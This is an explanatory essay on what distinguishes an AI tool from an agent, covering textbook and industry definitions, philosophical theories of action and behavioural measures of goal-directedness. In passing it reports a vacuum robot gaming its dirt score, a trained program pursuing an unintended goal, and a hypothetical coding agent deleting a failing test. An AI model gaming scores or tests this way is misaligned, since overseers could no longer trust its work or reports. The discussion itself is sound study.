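# When does an AI system stop being a tool and become an agent?

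## What is the difference between a tool and an agent?

A tool is something a person uses to do a job, while an agent does the job itself. Computer scientists have applied both words to software for decades. The distinction began to matter to many more people around 2023, when technology companies started building "AI agents" in earnest. These products use large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they can also run code, send email or fill in forms. People who ask whether such a product is a tool or an agent usually want to know what it will do next, how much harm it could do, or who is responsible for that harm.

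Under one workable pair of definitions, a tool is a system whose effects depend on a person choosing and carrying out each significant action, while an agent selects and carries out actions towards a goal itself. A hammer is clearly a tool in this sense, and a program that books a whole holiday after a one-line request is clearly an agent. Plenty of software is harder to classify, and writers on the subject have drawn the line in very different places.

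### The textbook definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the widest definition in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook since 1995. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, counts as an agent anything we can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that produce an effect. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A program receives keystrokes and files, and it acts by writing files, sending data over a network or just displaying something on a screen.

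The definition has a mathematical form. Call the agent's input at one instant a percept, write P* for the set of all possible histories of percepts, and write A for the set of available actions. The agent function is then

f : P* → A

which is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Take a thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees. Each percept is a temperature reading, the two actions are "heating on" and "heating off", and f gives "on" whenever the latest reading is below 20 and "off" otherwise. All the earlier readings drop out. It is a very dull agent function, but it is a complete one, so the thermostat qualifies.

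Textbook writers accept that result. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Simon Willison's *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* quotes another textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, whose list of agents includes worms, thermostats, companies and countries. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, Russell says the field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, some very simple.

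However, the textbook's definition doesn't prove that a thermostat or a chatbot is an agent in any strong sense. Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a way to analyse systems, and they don't mean it to sort everything in the world into agents and non-agents. They give the example of a pocket calculator, which one could describe as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =". That description would be correct but would not help anyone understand calculators. They think describing a machine as an agent is useful when it has a lot of computing power and faces nontrivial decisions.

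### Two senses of "tool"

The everyday sense of "tool" is nearly the opposite. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) notes that researchers have traditionally regarded business software as passive, something people act upon. Its example of a system without agency is an analytical program that offers insights only when a person starts it and leaves that person in complete control of the outcome. Steve Jobs drew the same contrast in a 1984 interview, which Willison also quotes. Jobs argued that the computers of the day were tools because they responded to requests, and that the next stage would be computers as "agents", which would start to anticipate what their users wanted.

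Engineers have since given "tool" a second sense, which causes confusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* explains that "tools" in this sense are the software an AI agent uses to act, such as a web browser or a command line. Saying that an agent has tools therefore doesn't imply that the agent is itself a tool. The term "software tools" is less likely to confuse readers.

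### Fifty years of definitions

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper, which described a program component as an active agent that plays its role "on cue according to a script". By contrast, *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and decides how to achieve what the user wants, "rather than following a fixed script".

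Researchers have used the word "agent" in many different ways. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". They separated a weak notion of an agent (a system that acts on its own, responds to its surroundings and takes initiative) from a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief and intention. Bent gives a recent example of how widely the usage varies. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one linked several language models together to make medical decisions, and the other trained programs by trial and error to play hide-and-seek. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions, starting with Russell and Norvig's. One from 2023 requires that a system's actions contribute to goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified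 in advance". That condition excludes a thermostat, because its maker specified its behavior in advance.

People who build software on language models have started to agree on what "agent" means. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025), who had once collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter, accepts that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But definitions still vary, even within one company. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model fills them in. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* counted as an agent any AI system with software tools that let it take actions. A program that reads each incoming invoice and always files it in the same three steps is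 a workflow by the first definition and an agent by the second. The researchers chose the second definition because they could see individual uses of software tools by customers' programs, but often not how those programs were built.

Outside engineering, "agent" has other meanings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses it for systems that can do work for people independently, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has in mind something like an employee or an intern. Official bodies have added the term "agentic AI". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses it in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* for several coordinated agents that divide a task between them. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise a similar definition from the European Union's data protection supervisor, arguing that one AI system with software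 tools already has what matters. They seem right, since a single program with the password to a database can delete the database.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The step from there to an agent is surprisingly small, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, surrounds the model and runs a cycle:

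1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available software tools, a description of which files and networks are open to the system, and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces text. This is either a message for the user or a request to use a software tool, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If it is a request, the harness runs the command on the computer and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
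4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further request.

One instruction from a user can set off hundreds of these requests. The main result is often the changed code on the user's machine, and the closing message ("I added the file you asked for") is only a record of that change.

In both a chatbot and Codex, the model turns text into more text. In Codex, the harness executes some of that text as commands. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Codex sends it the whole history each time. Bent proposes that an agent must keep track of the state of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. The model behind Codex would meet that requirement only with its harness.

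It helps to separate the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the model together with its software, instructions, tools and permissions. Permissions are the accounts, credentials and software through which a system can affect the world. Writers often switch between the two meanings. An Anthropic post defines an agent as "an AI model", but a few lines later it lists the model as one of an agent's four components, along with the harness, the tools and the environment in which they run. The post's example supports the second usage, since Claude can read a travel receipt without software tools but cannot file it.

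Osmond and Jego argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has zero agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with the power to write to a database is highly agentic. They are right about where actions come from, but they underrate the model. A weak model in a loop may fail at a task that a strong one finishes, and Anthropic observes that a single new generation of model can shift what agents are able to do. Still, we can't say whether a model is an agent without knowing what it is connected to. Sometimes changing a setting is enough to change the answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, but the user can turn approvals off. The same program and model then act without anyone approving each step. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps.

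### Four cases

Four examples put pressure on the definitions in different places.

A thermostat is hard to classify because it keeps a room at a set temperature without anyone's help, yet calling it an agent adds nothing to what an engineer can learn from its wiring diagram. A route planner that only recommends routes seems clearly a tool, since the driver does the driving. It is harder to classify when drivers follow its recommendations without looking at the map, because the software is then, in practice, choosing the route. A chatbot that answers one question changes nothing except through the person who reads the answer, but it may contain the same model that runs someone else's servers. A coding agent with access to software that customers are using is an agent by almost any account, but it is hard to say who is responsible for a step that no person chose.

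| Who counts as an agent? | Thermostat | Route planner | Chatbot, one answer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Selects and carries out actions towards a goal | yes, barely | no | no | yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026: AI system with software tools for action | no | no | no | yes |
| Bent: lasting effects, planning towards adaptable goals, awareness of state | no | no | no | yes |

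Bent explicitly excludes basic chatbots. Most of the other entries follow from the wording of each definition, but a few are debatable. For example, a route planner that fetches live traffic data uses other software, but only to inform its advice.

### Three jobs for one distinction

Definitions differ partly because people use the distinction for different purposes. One purpose is to predict behaviour, and the test is then whether it helps to describe the system in terms of what it is trying to achieve. A calculator fails this test. Russell and Norvig give an example that passes. Suppose a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A machine that is good at maximising this score will clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. Someone could predict this by asking what earns the most points, but not by thinking of the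 machine only as a vacuum cleaner.

Another use of the distinction is to judge danger, which depends heavily on what a system can act on. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million uses of software tools from 1 to 10, once for risk and once for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine automated checks on the health of a computer system scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. By these scores, a rule that treated the more autonomous activity as the more dangerous one would rank the two in the wrong order. The scores are rough, and the researchers could not tell which actions were real and which were simulations, so the scores support little more than comparisons.

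The third use of the distinction is to assign responsibility. The law has long defined an agent as a person who acts for another, the principal, with the principal's assent and under the principal's control. An AI agent fits this definition badly. Willison points out that software cannot take responsibility for what it does, whatever people call it, so the responsible party must be a person, and there may be more than one. Osmond and Jego describe a developer that makes a model freely available and a company that turns it into a system that acts, by putting it in a loop and connecting it to a live database.

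The historian Yuval Harari has claimed that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions by itself and might take power away from people. Margaryan (2025) responds in *AI is not an agent* that it is a tool, because agents act with forethought, intention and the ability to reflect on themselves, which machines at present lack. She argues that calling machines agents takes agency away from people and gives it to machines, or really to those who control them. Harari is mostly judging how dangerous AI is, while Margaryan is mostly worried about who stays in control and who is accountable, so they could both be right. They do disagree on the philosophical question of what internal capacities an agent must have. Forethought is the weakest of Margaryan's criteria for excluding machines, since coding agents now make plans and revise them as results come in.

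The coding agent shows why predicting behaviour, judging danger and assigning responsibility don't all have to use the same line between tool and agent. Suppose a company runs the agent on its customer database, with a password that lets it change records. If the company switches to a read-only password, the agent can do far less damage, although it could still leak the records, so a line based on danger ought to move. A line for predicting behaviour has little reason to move, because the agent will still most likely try things, read the errors and try again. Now suppose the agent has the original password, but an employee set it up against the company's rules. Its behaviour and the danger are the same as at the start, but the employee is now a candidate for blame, so only a line based on responsibility ought to move.

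## What do philosophers require of an agent?

Philosophers usually approach agency by asking how the things a person does differ from the things that happen to her. Her arm goes up when she raises it, but it may also go up when someone tickles her in her sleep. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it. Theories of agency are mostly attempts to answer that question.

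The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* separates three kinds of activity. A fire is active when it burns a log, ants are active in a richer sense when they build a nest, and people also act intentionally, such as when they knit a sweater. Most philosophers of action have worked on this last kind. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks starting there makes simpler agents difficult to explain. A theory made to fit people may also exclude a machine for the wrong reason.

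Philosophers now also use "agent" as the AI industry's technical term. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and had to allow for both this use and agency in the sense of intentional action. So a philosopher can, without contradiction, call Codex an AI agent and deny that it has agency.

### Acting for reasons

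Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* set out what philosophers now call the standard theory. He held that an action has a "primary reason", a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will help bring it about. This pair both explains and causes the action. The encyclopedia's example is Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Later versions, following Michael Bratman, put an intention between the reason and the movement. For example, a person who wants clean teeth must also decide to go to the dentist, and she can then plan the rest of her week around the appointment.

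Davidson's best argument is that without appealing to causes, we can't distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason he merely had. Suppose Larry also wanted cream soda and knew that the barber sold it. Both reasons would justify the trip. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, the difference must be that only the wish for a haircut caused him to go.

Some philosophers reply that purposes can identify the reason someone acted on, without appeal to causes. They ask what Larry would have done if the barber had stopped selling soda, or had stopped cutting hair. An engineer can similarly ask whether a coding agent that deleted a failing test would have deleted it if it had passed. The answer is evidence of what the deletion was for, although Davidson would still want to know what inside the system makes the answer true.

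Davidson himself described the main difficulty for the standard theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man hanging from his rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Software could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a coding agent writes in its plan that deleting some old logs would free up space, and a faulty harness runs that sentence as a command and deletes them. The plan caused the deletion and matches it, but the system never carried out the plan. One common reply is that a reason must guide the movement throughout, as well as start it. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way even if the rope had been sticky, so nothing was guiding them. Philosophers have proposed many other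 repairs but have not agreed on any.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) presents the main rival to the standard theory, although it is often cited alongside Davidson's paper as a source for that theory. In her view, an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is sending poisoned water to a house because he wants to kill the people in it. If he answers instead that he didn't know he was pumping, then he was not pumping intentionally. Anscombe concluded that agents know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Davidson's counterexample was a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. Some of Anscombe's followers have responded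 by giving up her more ambitious claims about this knowledge.

A coding agent can answer a series of "Why?" questions fluently. It might answer that it opened a file to find a faulty function, and that it was looking for the function in order to fix a bug. But these answers alone don't show whether they describe what organised the system's behaviour. The plan in its prompt might have had as little to do with its next command as the cream soda had to do with Larry's trip.

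Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply the standard theory to AI. They reason that AI systems are not known to have the mental states philosophers have discussed, which suggests that the systems lack genuine agency. But if nobody knows whether AI systems have these states, we should suspend judgement. Much also depends on what a belief is. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that on some views a system believes something if it has the right dispositions to act, and on others if it has the right internal representations. Some AI systems could have beliefs on either kind of view, but Ward finds the evidence about language models inconclusive. Davidson also held that every action is a bodily movement, which would exclude software, but his argument about reasons does not require an agent to have a body.

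### Agency as a useful description

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) classifies systems by how we can predict their behaviour, without settling what is inside them. We can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and working out what it ought to do. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance. Anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail is an intentional system, and he thought that having beliefs and desires amounts to no more than this.

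In his best argument, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the path of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order shares in General Motors and correctly predict each movement of his finger on the telephone. But they don't see that he could have placed the same order in other words, or by letter, with the same effect on the market. Someone who sees a man buying shares has noticed a real pattern that the Martians have missed.

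Dennett counted something as an agent only if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it will do. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best possible place adds nothing, because we already knew that it would stay put. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, because this helps a little with prediction. Such descriptions help more as machines become more complicated, and he saw no sharp line between thermostats and people.

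A harder problem is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. An engineer who can read a route planner's code may not need to think about its goals, but a passenger does. Dennett replied that a pattern can be real even if some observers have no use for it. This is convincing for chess programs, since even their programmers have to ask what the machine is trying to do when they play against it. For simpler devices, though, how much agency they have still seems to depend partly on what else the observer knows.

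Ward uses the intentional stance to define agency for AI systems in two ways. In the first, a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. In the second, it has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The two definitions are not equivalent, although the paper treats them as essentially so. A chess program easily meets the first but fails the second, because it can only play chess. Computer scientists have also based formal measures of goal-directedness on the intentional stance. Critics object that an enormous lookup table, or a model playing a role, could satisfy any test of this kind.

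### Guidance, and wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt thought the standard theory was wrong to define action by what happens before a movement. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he describes a driver who lets his car coast downhill. The driver may never touch the pedals, but he guides the car's movement because he is ready to brake. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action when the agent guides it as it happens and is ready to correct it. The climber's movement was not an action by this condition, because he was not guiding his hands.

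Frankfurt's best argument compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. Frankfurt took the difference between them to be the same as the difference between a person who raises her arm and one whose arm somebody else lifts. If he is right, we can't explain that difference with anything spiders lack, such as reflecting on reasons. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* object that spiders may have intentions. That would weaken the argument against Davidson, but guidance would still be a good candidate for what people and spiders share. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, goes further and recommends abandoning causal theories altogether, because control is what identifies agency.

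Guidance alone isn't enough for agency, because many bodily processes are guided too. When the light fades, a mechanism in the eye widens the pupils, and we don't say that the person widened them. Frankfurt therefore required that the guidance come from the creature itself and not just from a part of it, but he said little about how to tell the two apart.

In an earlier paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt asked instead what makes someone a person. His answer was a certain kind of desire about desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him. Frankfurt called this second kind of want a second-order volition. A "wanton" has no such volitions. He follows his strongest desire and doesn't care which one it is, though he may deliberate very well about how to satisfy it. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain that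 neither the addict nor the wanton has free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the addict's will is not the one he wants and the wanton has no view about his will.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants when the others don't. Frankfurt's answer is that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, after which no further question arises about higher-order desires. One may still wonder how such a commitment differs from another strong desire.

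A wanton is an agent but not a person, and a capable AI system could well be a wanton. It might work on a task for days, revising its plans, without ever forming a view on whether it should want the task done. Ward knew of no test for this sort of self-reflection in AI systems.

### Agents that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from bacteria instead of people. They require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane (individuality). It must also actively change how it interacts with those surroundings (interactional asymmetry) and regulate these interactions by its own norms (normativity). A system with norms can fail to meet them, as a bacterium does when it fails to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

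They test the conditions on examples. A kitten is an individual, and warmth from its mother serves its needs, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten is not the agent. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but follow none of the person's norms. A bacterium whose metabolism regulates how it swims towards food meets all three conditions.

Interactional asymmetry turns out to be hard to define. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about which changes come first don't settle it either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way nearly all the way down. The authors' solution takes three equations:

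dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is all the conditions that shape how they affect each other. In the first two equations, the relationship is symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third equation adds an asymmetry: during some interval T, the system changes p, the part of those conditions within its reach. The diver's muscles do this when they take her from standing on solid ground to free fall. An agent can make such changes repeatedly and systematically, while its environment typically doesn't.

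The argument for requiring an agent to have its own individuality and norms is that the alternative leads to a regress. The parts of a clock count as one thing because people use them to tell the time. If agents were like that, each would need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and that observer would need another. Organisms stop the regress because they maintain themselves. In the full definition, an agent is therefore a network of processes that would run down if separated. It adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

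An obvious objection is that people do many things that don't help to keep them alive, and some that kill them. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that the processes need not be biological. Habits and social roles can also sustain themselves and have their own norms, so life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. This makes the account more plausible for people, but it also makes it harder to exclude every possible machine. A program that had to earn the money for its own servers, and that ceased to exist when the money ran out, would come much closer to qualifying as an agent than today's coding agents do. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, raises a more basic question, which Dennett would also have asked, about whether agency is an essential feature of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

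### Definitions that fit machines

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders wanted a definition that could apply to software without settling any questions about minds. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they define an agent as a system that is interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer is tracking. Their examples include a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a series of games sees the machine adapt, but someone who knows how the beads work sees it follow one fixed rule throughout.

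This approach lets people compare a company, a program and a human being on the same terms, but it also means that a system seems to gain or lose agency whenever somebody looks at it differently. Floridi and Sanders would answer that the purpose of an inquiry determines the right level of abstraction. A safety inspector who wants to know whether a program may behave differently next month should look at a series of games rather than at the beads.

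In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that programs trained by reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead may count as acting for reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung gives each system a profile instead of applying a single threshold. The profile records how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it acts for reasons. A route planner would score well on planning and badly on direct effects. A profile is more informative than a yes or a no, but anyone deciding whether a system needs a licence, for example, must still choose a cut-off.

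### The accounts applied to four cases

| Account | Thermostat | Route planner | Chatbot, one answer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory: beliefs, desires and intentions cause the action | no | no | disputed | disputed |
| Dennett: the intentional stance predicts it well | barely | yes, narrowly | disputed | yes |
| Frankfurt: it guides its own movements | disputed | no | barely | yes, as a system |
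| Frankfurt on persons: second-order volitions | no | no | no evidence | no evidence |
| Biological account: individuality, asymmetry, norms of its own | no | no | no | no |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous, adaptable | no | depends on level | depends on level | depends on level |

The standard theory doesn't settle whether the chatbot and the coding agent are agents, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or desires. The case for the coding agent is stronger, since it acts on its plans and changes them when they fail.

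A route planner does well by Dennett's test. If we assume that it wants to get us home quickly and knows about the roadworks, we can predict its advice without reading the code. This approach works for the chatbot only if its answers are stable. Ward notes that language models may change their behaviour because of incidental features of a prompt. If rewording a question changes the answer, assuming a goal doesn't help us much to predict it.

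The thermostat is a borderline case of guidance. It corrects the temperature when somebody opens a window, which makes it look like Frankfurt's coasting driver. But it also closely resembles the mechanism that widens the pupils, except that it isn't part of a larger creature. The coding agent does guide its behavior, by reading error messages and trying again, but only if we count the model and harness together.

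Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency give different results depending on the level of abstraction used to describe a system. A coding agent seems to learn over an afternoon's work because everything it has read stays in the prompt and changes what it does next. An engineer who examines only the trained network would see no learning, because its weights don't change during that time.

### Do purposes set from outside count?

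A popular argument says that the whole discussion is beside the point, because a machine's purposes are never its own. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that existing AI systems are tools that carry out purposes set by others. The argument has this structure:

1. An agent acts on intentions of its own.
2. People set the purposes of every AI system from outside.
3. A purpose that comes from outside is not the system's own.
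4. Therefore no AI system is an agent.

Rehak's argument depends mainly on step 3, which is left unstated. That step has awkward consequences for human beings. Evolution gave us hunger and a fear of heights, and our parents and teachers gave us many of our other aims. Parents have purposes, as engineers do, even if evolution does not. A couple may bring up their daughter to take over the family farm, and if she grows up wanting to farm, the desire is hers even though they instilled it. Employees also get most of their goals at work from someone else, and they are still agents when they pursue them.

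A defender of the argument could say that the daughter can think again and become a dentist. That does distinguish her from most software, but by her ability to reflect on her purpose and change it rather than by where the purpose came from. Frankfurt required roughly this ability of a person, but he counted spiders and wantons as agents even though they lack it.

Barandiaran and colleagues provide a better version. They too deny that a designer's norms can make a machine an agent. But they allow that norms humans get from society can count, because the individual internalises them, acts on them, and is affected by succeeding or failing. A coding agent falls short of this standard because nothing happens to it if the code doesn't work. Failures during training do change the model, but the developers arrange those changes for their own ends, and the model does not depend on success to keep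 itself going the way a bacterium does.

Step 2 has problems as well. Developers who train a model choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write its goals into it directly. As Ward notes, a system trained with a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. For example, in 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. No one had chosen that goal, and anyone predicting the program's behaviour from its designers' purpose would have got it wrong.

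Rehak attributes surprising behaviour in digital systems to complex randomness or error, and says that they contain no intentions and no internal representation of their situation. Running past the coin was an error from the designers' point of view, but it was a systematic one, and "go right" predicts it better than "randomness" does. Rehak's denial of internal representations also goes further than the evidence, since much research has looked for them in language models, with results that Ward calls inconclusive. However, an unintended disposition isn't enough for agency. A badly made lock may open whenever it rains, against its maker's wishes, without being an agent. The coin experiment therefore undermines the claim that designers set all of a system's purposes, but it doesn't prove that the program was an agent.

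Rehak shares Margaryan's worry about accountability, because calling software an agent draws attention away from the companies behind it. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but the software could still be an agent, since an organisation can be responsible for agents it sends out to do its work.

### Agency, consciousness and blame

None of the five accounts explicitly requires consciousness. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers like the concept of agency partly because it lets them discuss behaviour without arguing endlessly over what a mind or a conscious being is. Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separates functional aspects of agency, which concern how a system behaves, from felt aspects, such as a person's sense that an idea or an action is her own. A system might have the functional aspects without the felt ones. Consciousness can also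 occur without agency, at least for a while. The kitten, for example, presumably feels its mother's warmth.

Philosophers usually call an agent a moral agent if it can be responsible for what it does, so that praise and blame make sense. A moral patient is something that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) calls things that are active but have no moral status "ordinary" agents, and includes AI systems among them.

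Schmitz and Bryson's reason is that anything that takes part in a system of accountability must respond reliably to penalties. A civil servant, for example, follows the rules partly because she values her job, her income and her freedom, and the law relies on such reactions. Schmitz and Bryson trace this responsiveness partly to our ability to suffer. AI systems do respond to penalties during training, but developers use these penalties to alter a model, which is more like repairing a machine than fining an employee. A system already in use will not necessarily behave better if someone threatens it with a fine.

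None of the five accounts makes agency sufficient for blame. A toddler acts on beliefs and desires, and we can predict a dog well by asking what it wants, but we don't hold either responsible in the way we would an adult. Bacteria meet the biological conditions for agency. Frankfurt's account of persons comes closest. McDonald reads him as defining a morally responsible person in terms of effective higher-order desires, which is a much stronger condition than guiding one's own movements. Even then, Frankfurt allowed that someone's second-order volitions might have nothing to do with morality. Rehak, by contrast, includes responsibility in the definition of agency, along with a moment of conscious decision. Every agent is then responsible by definition, so we would have to find out whether a system can be responsible before we could call it an agent.

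Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent, including a program, but they distinguish being accountable from being responsible. A program that wipes a hospital's records is accountable in their sense because it is the source of the harm, and the right response may be to repair, disconnect or delete it. Blaming it would be pointless because it lacks the kind of intentions that blame requires. Most other philosophers would also disconnect such a program, but they would say it isn't a moral agent.

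## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Dennett and Ward both treat it as a matter of degree, so in principle it could be quantified. An engineer might want to know whether this year's coding agent is more goal-directed than last year's. Reading goals directly from a trained network is still difficult, so most proposals measure goal-directedness from the system's behaviour.

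Four papers published between 2018 and 2025 propose different ways to measure goal-directedness from behaviour, and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-wrote three of them. All four work with a system's policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation, usually as a set of probabilities.

### A goal or a fixed rule?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" explanation is a fixed rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best. An observer works out how probable each kind of explanation makes the observed actions, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

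P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the actions, given what the system perceived, averaged over all the goals the observer is considering. M_d is their probability averaged over all the fixed rules. The formula assumes that the observer initially considers an agent and a device equally likely.

The researchers tried this on a simulated grid, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. The fixed rules could depend only on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The only goals they considered were reaching one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each explanation, so the smaller number in each row marks the better explanation.

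| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, narrowly |

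On the magenta path, the difference of 6.85 means the agent explanation makes the triangle's moves about 940 times more probable than the device explanation does. Neither explanation fits the random path well, and the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple fixed rule would be unlikely to get there.

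The results depend on which explanations the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before it arrived. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the agent explanation scores 92.14, much worse than the device explanation's 64.49. If the observer lets agents change goals occasionally, the agent explanation scores 30.30, much better than the device explanation. Similarly, the wall-following triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four the observer considered.

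Orseau and colleagues also suggest a more general version, in which an explanation's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. But any agent can also be described as a device whose fixed rule includes a planning program, so the device explanation is at most the length of that program longer than the agent explanation. They consider penalising computing time as well, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because planning time isn't counted in an agent explanation. They would correct for this by penalising goals more heavily. Someone has to choose these penalties, and the researchers describe the resulting probability as subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

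Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). They contrast it with a network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that picks good moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. By this measure, a system can be an agent without doing any planning.

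### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method looks only at what a system actually does, and so may mistake a lucky accident for an agent, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The example is a little unfair, because "stays where it is" describes the rock more simply than any goal does, and Orseau and colleagues make much the same point about a falling stone. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that when a system makes just one choice between two options, every description of its behaviour is very short, so comparing their lengths can't tell us much.

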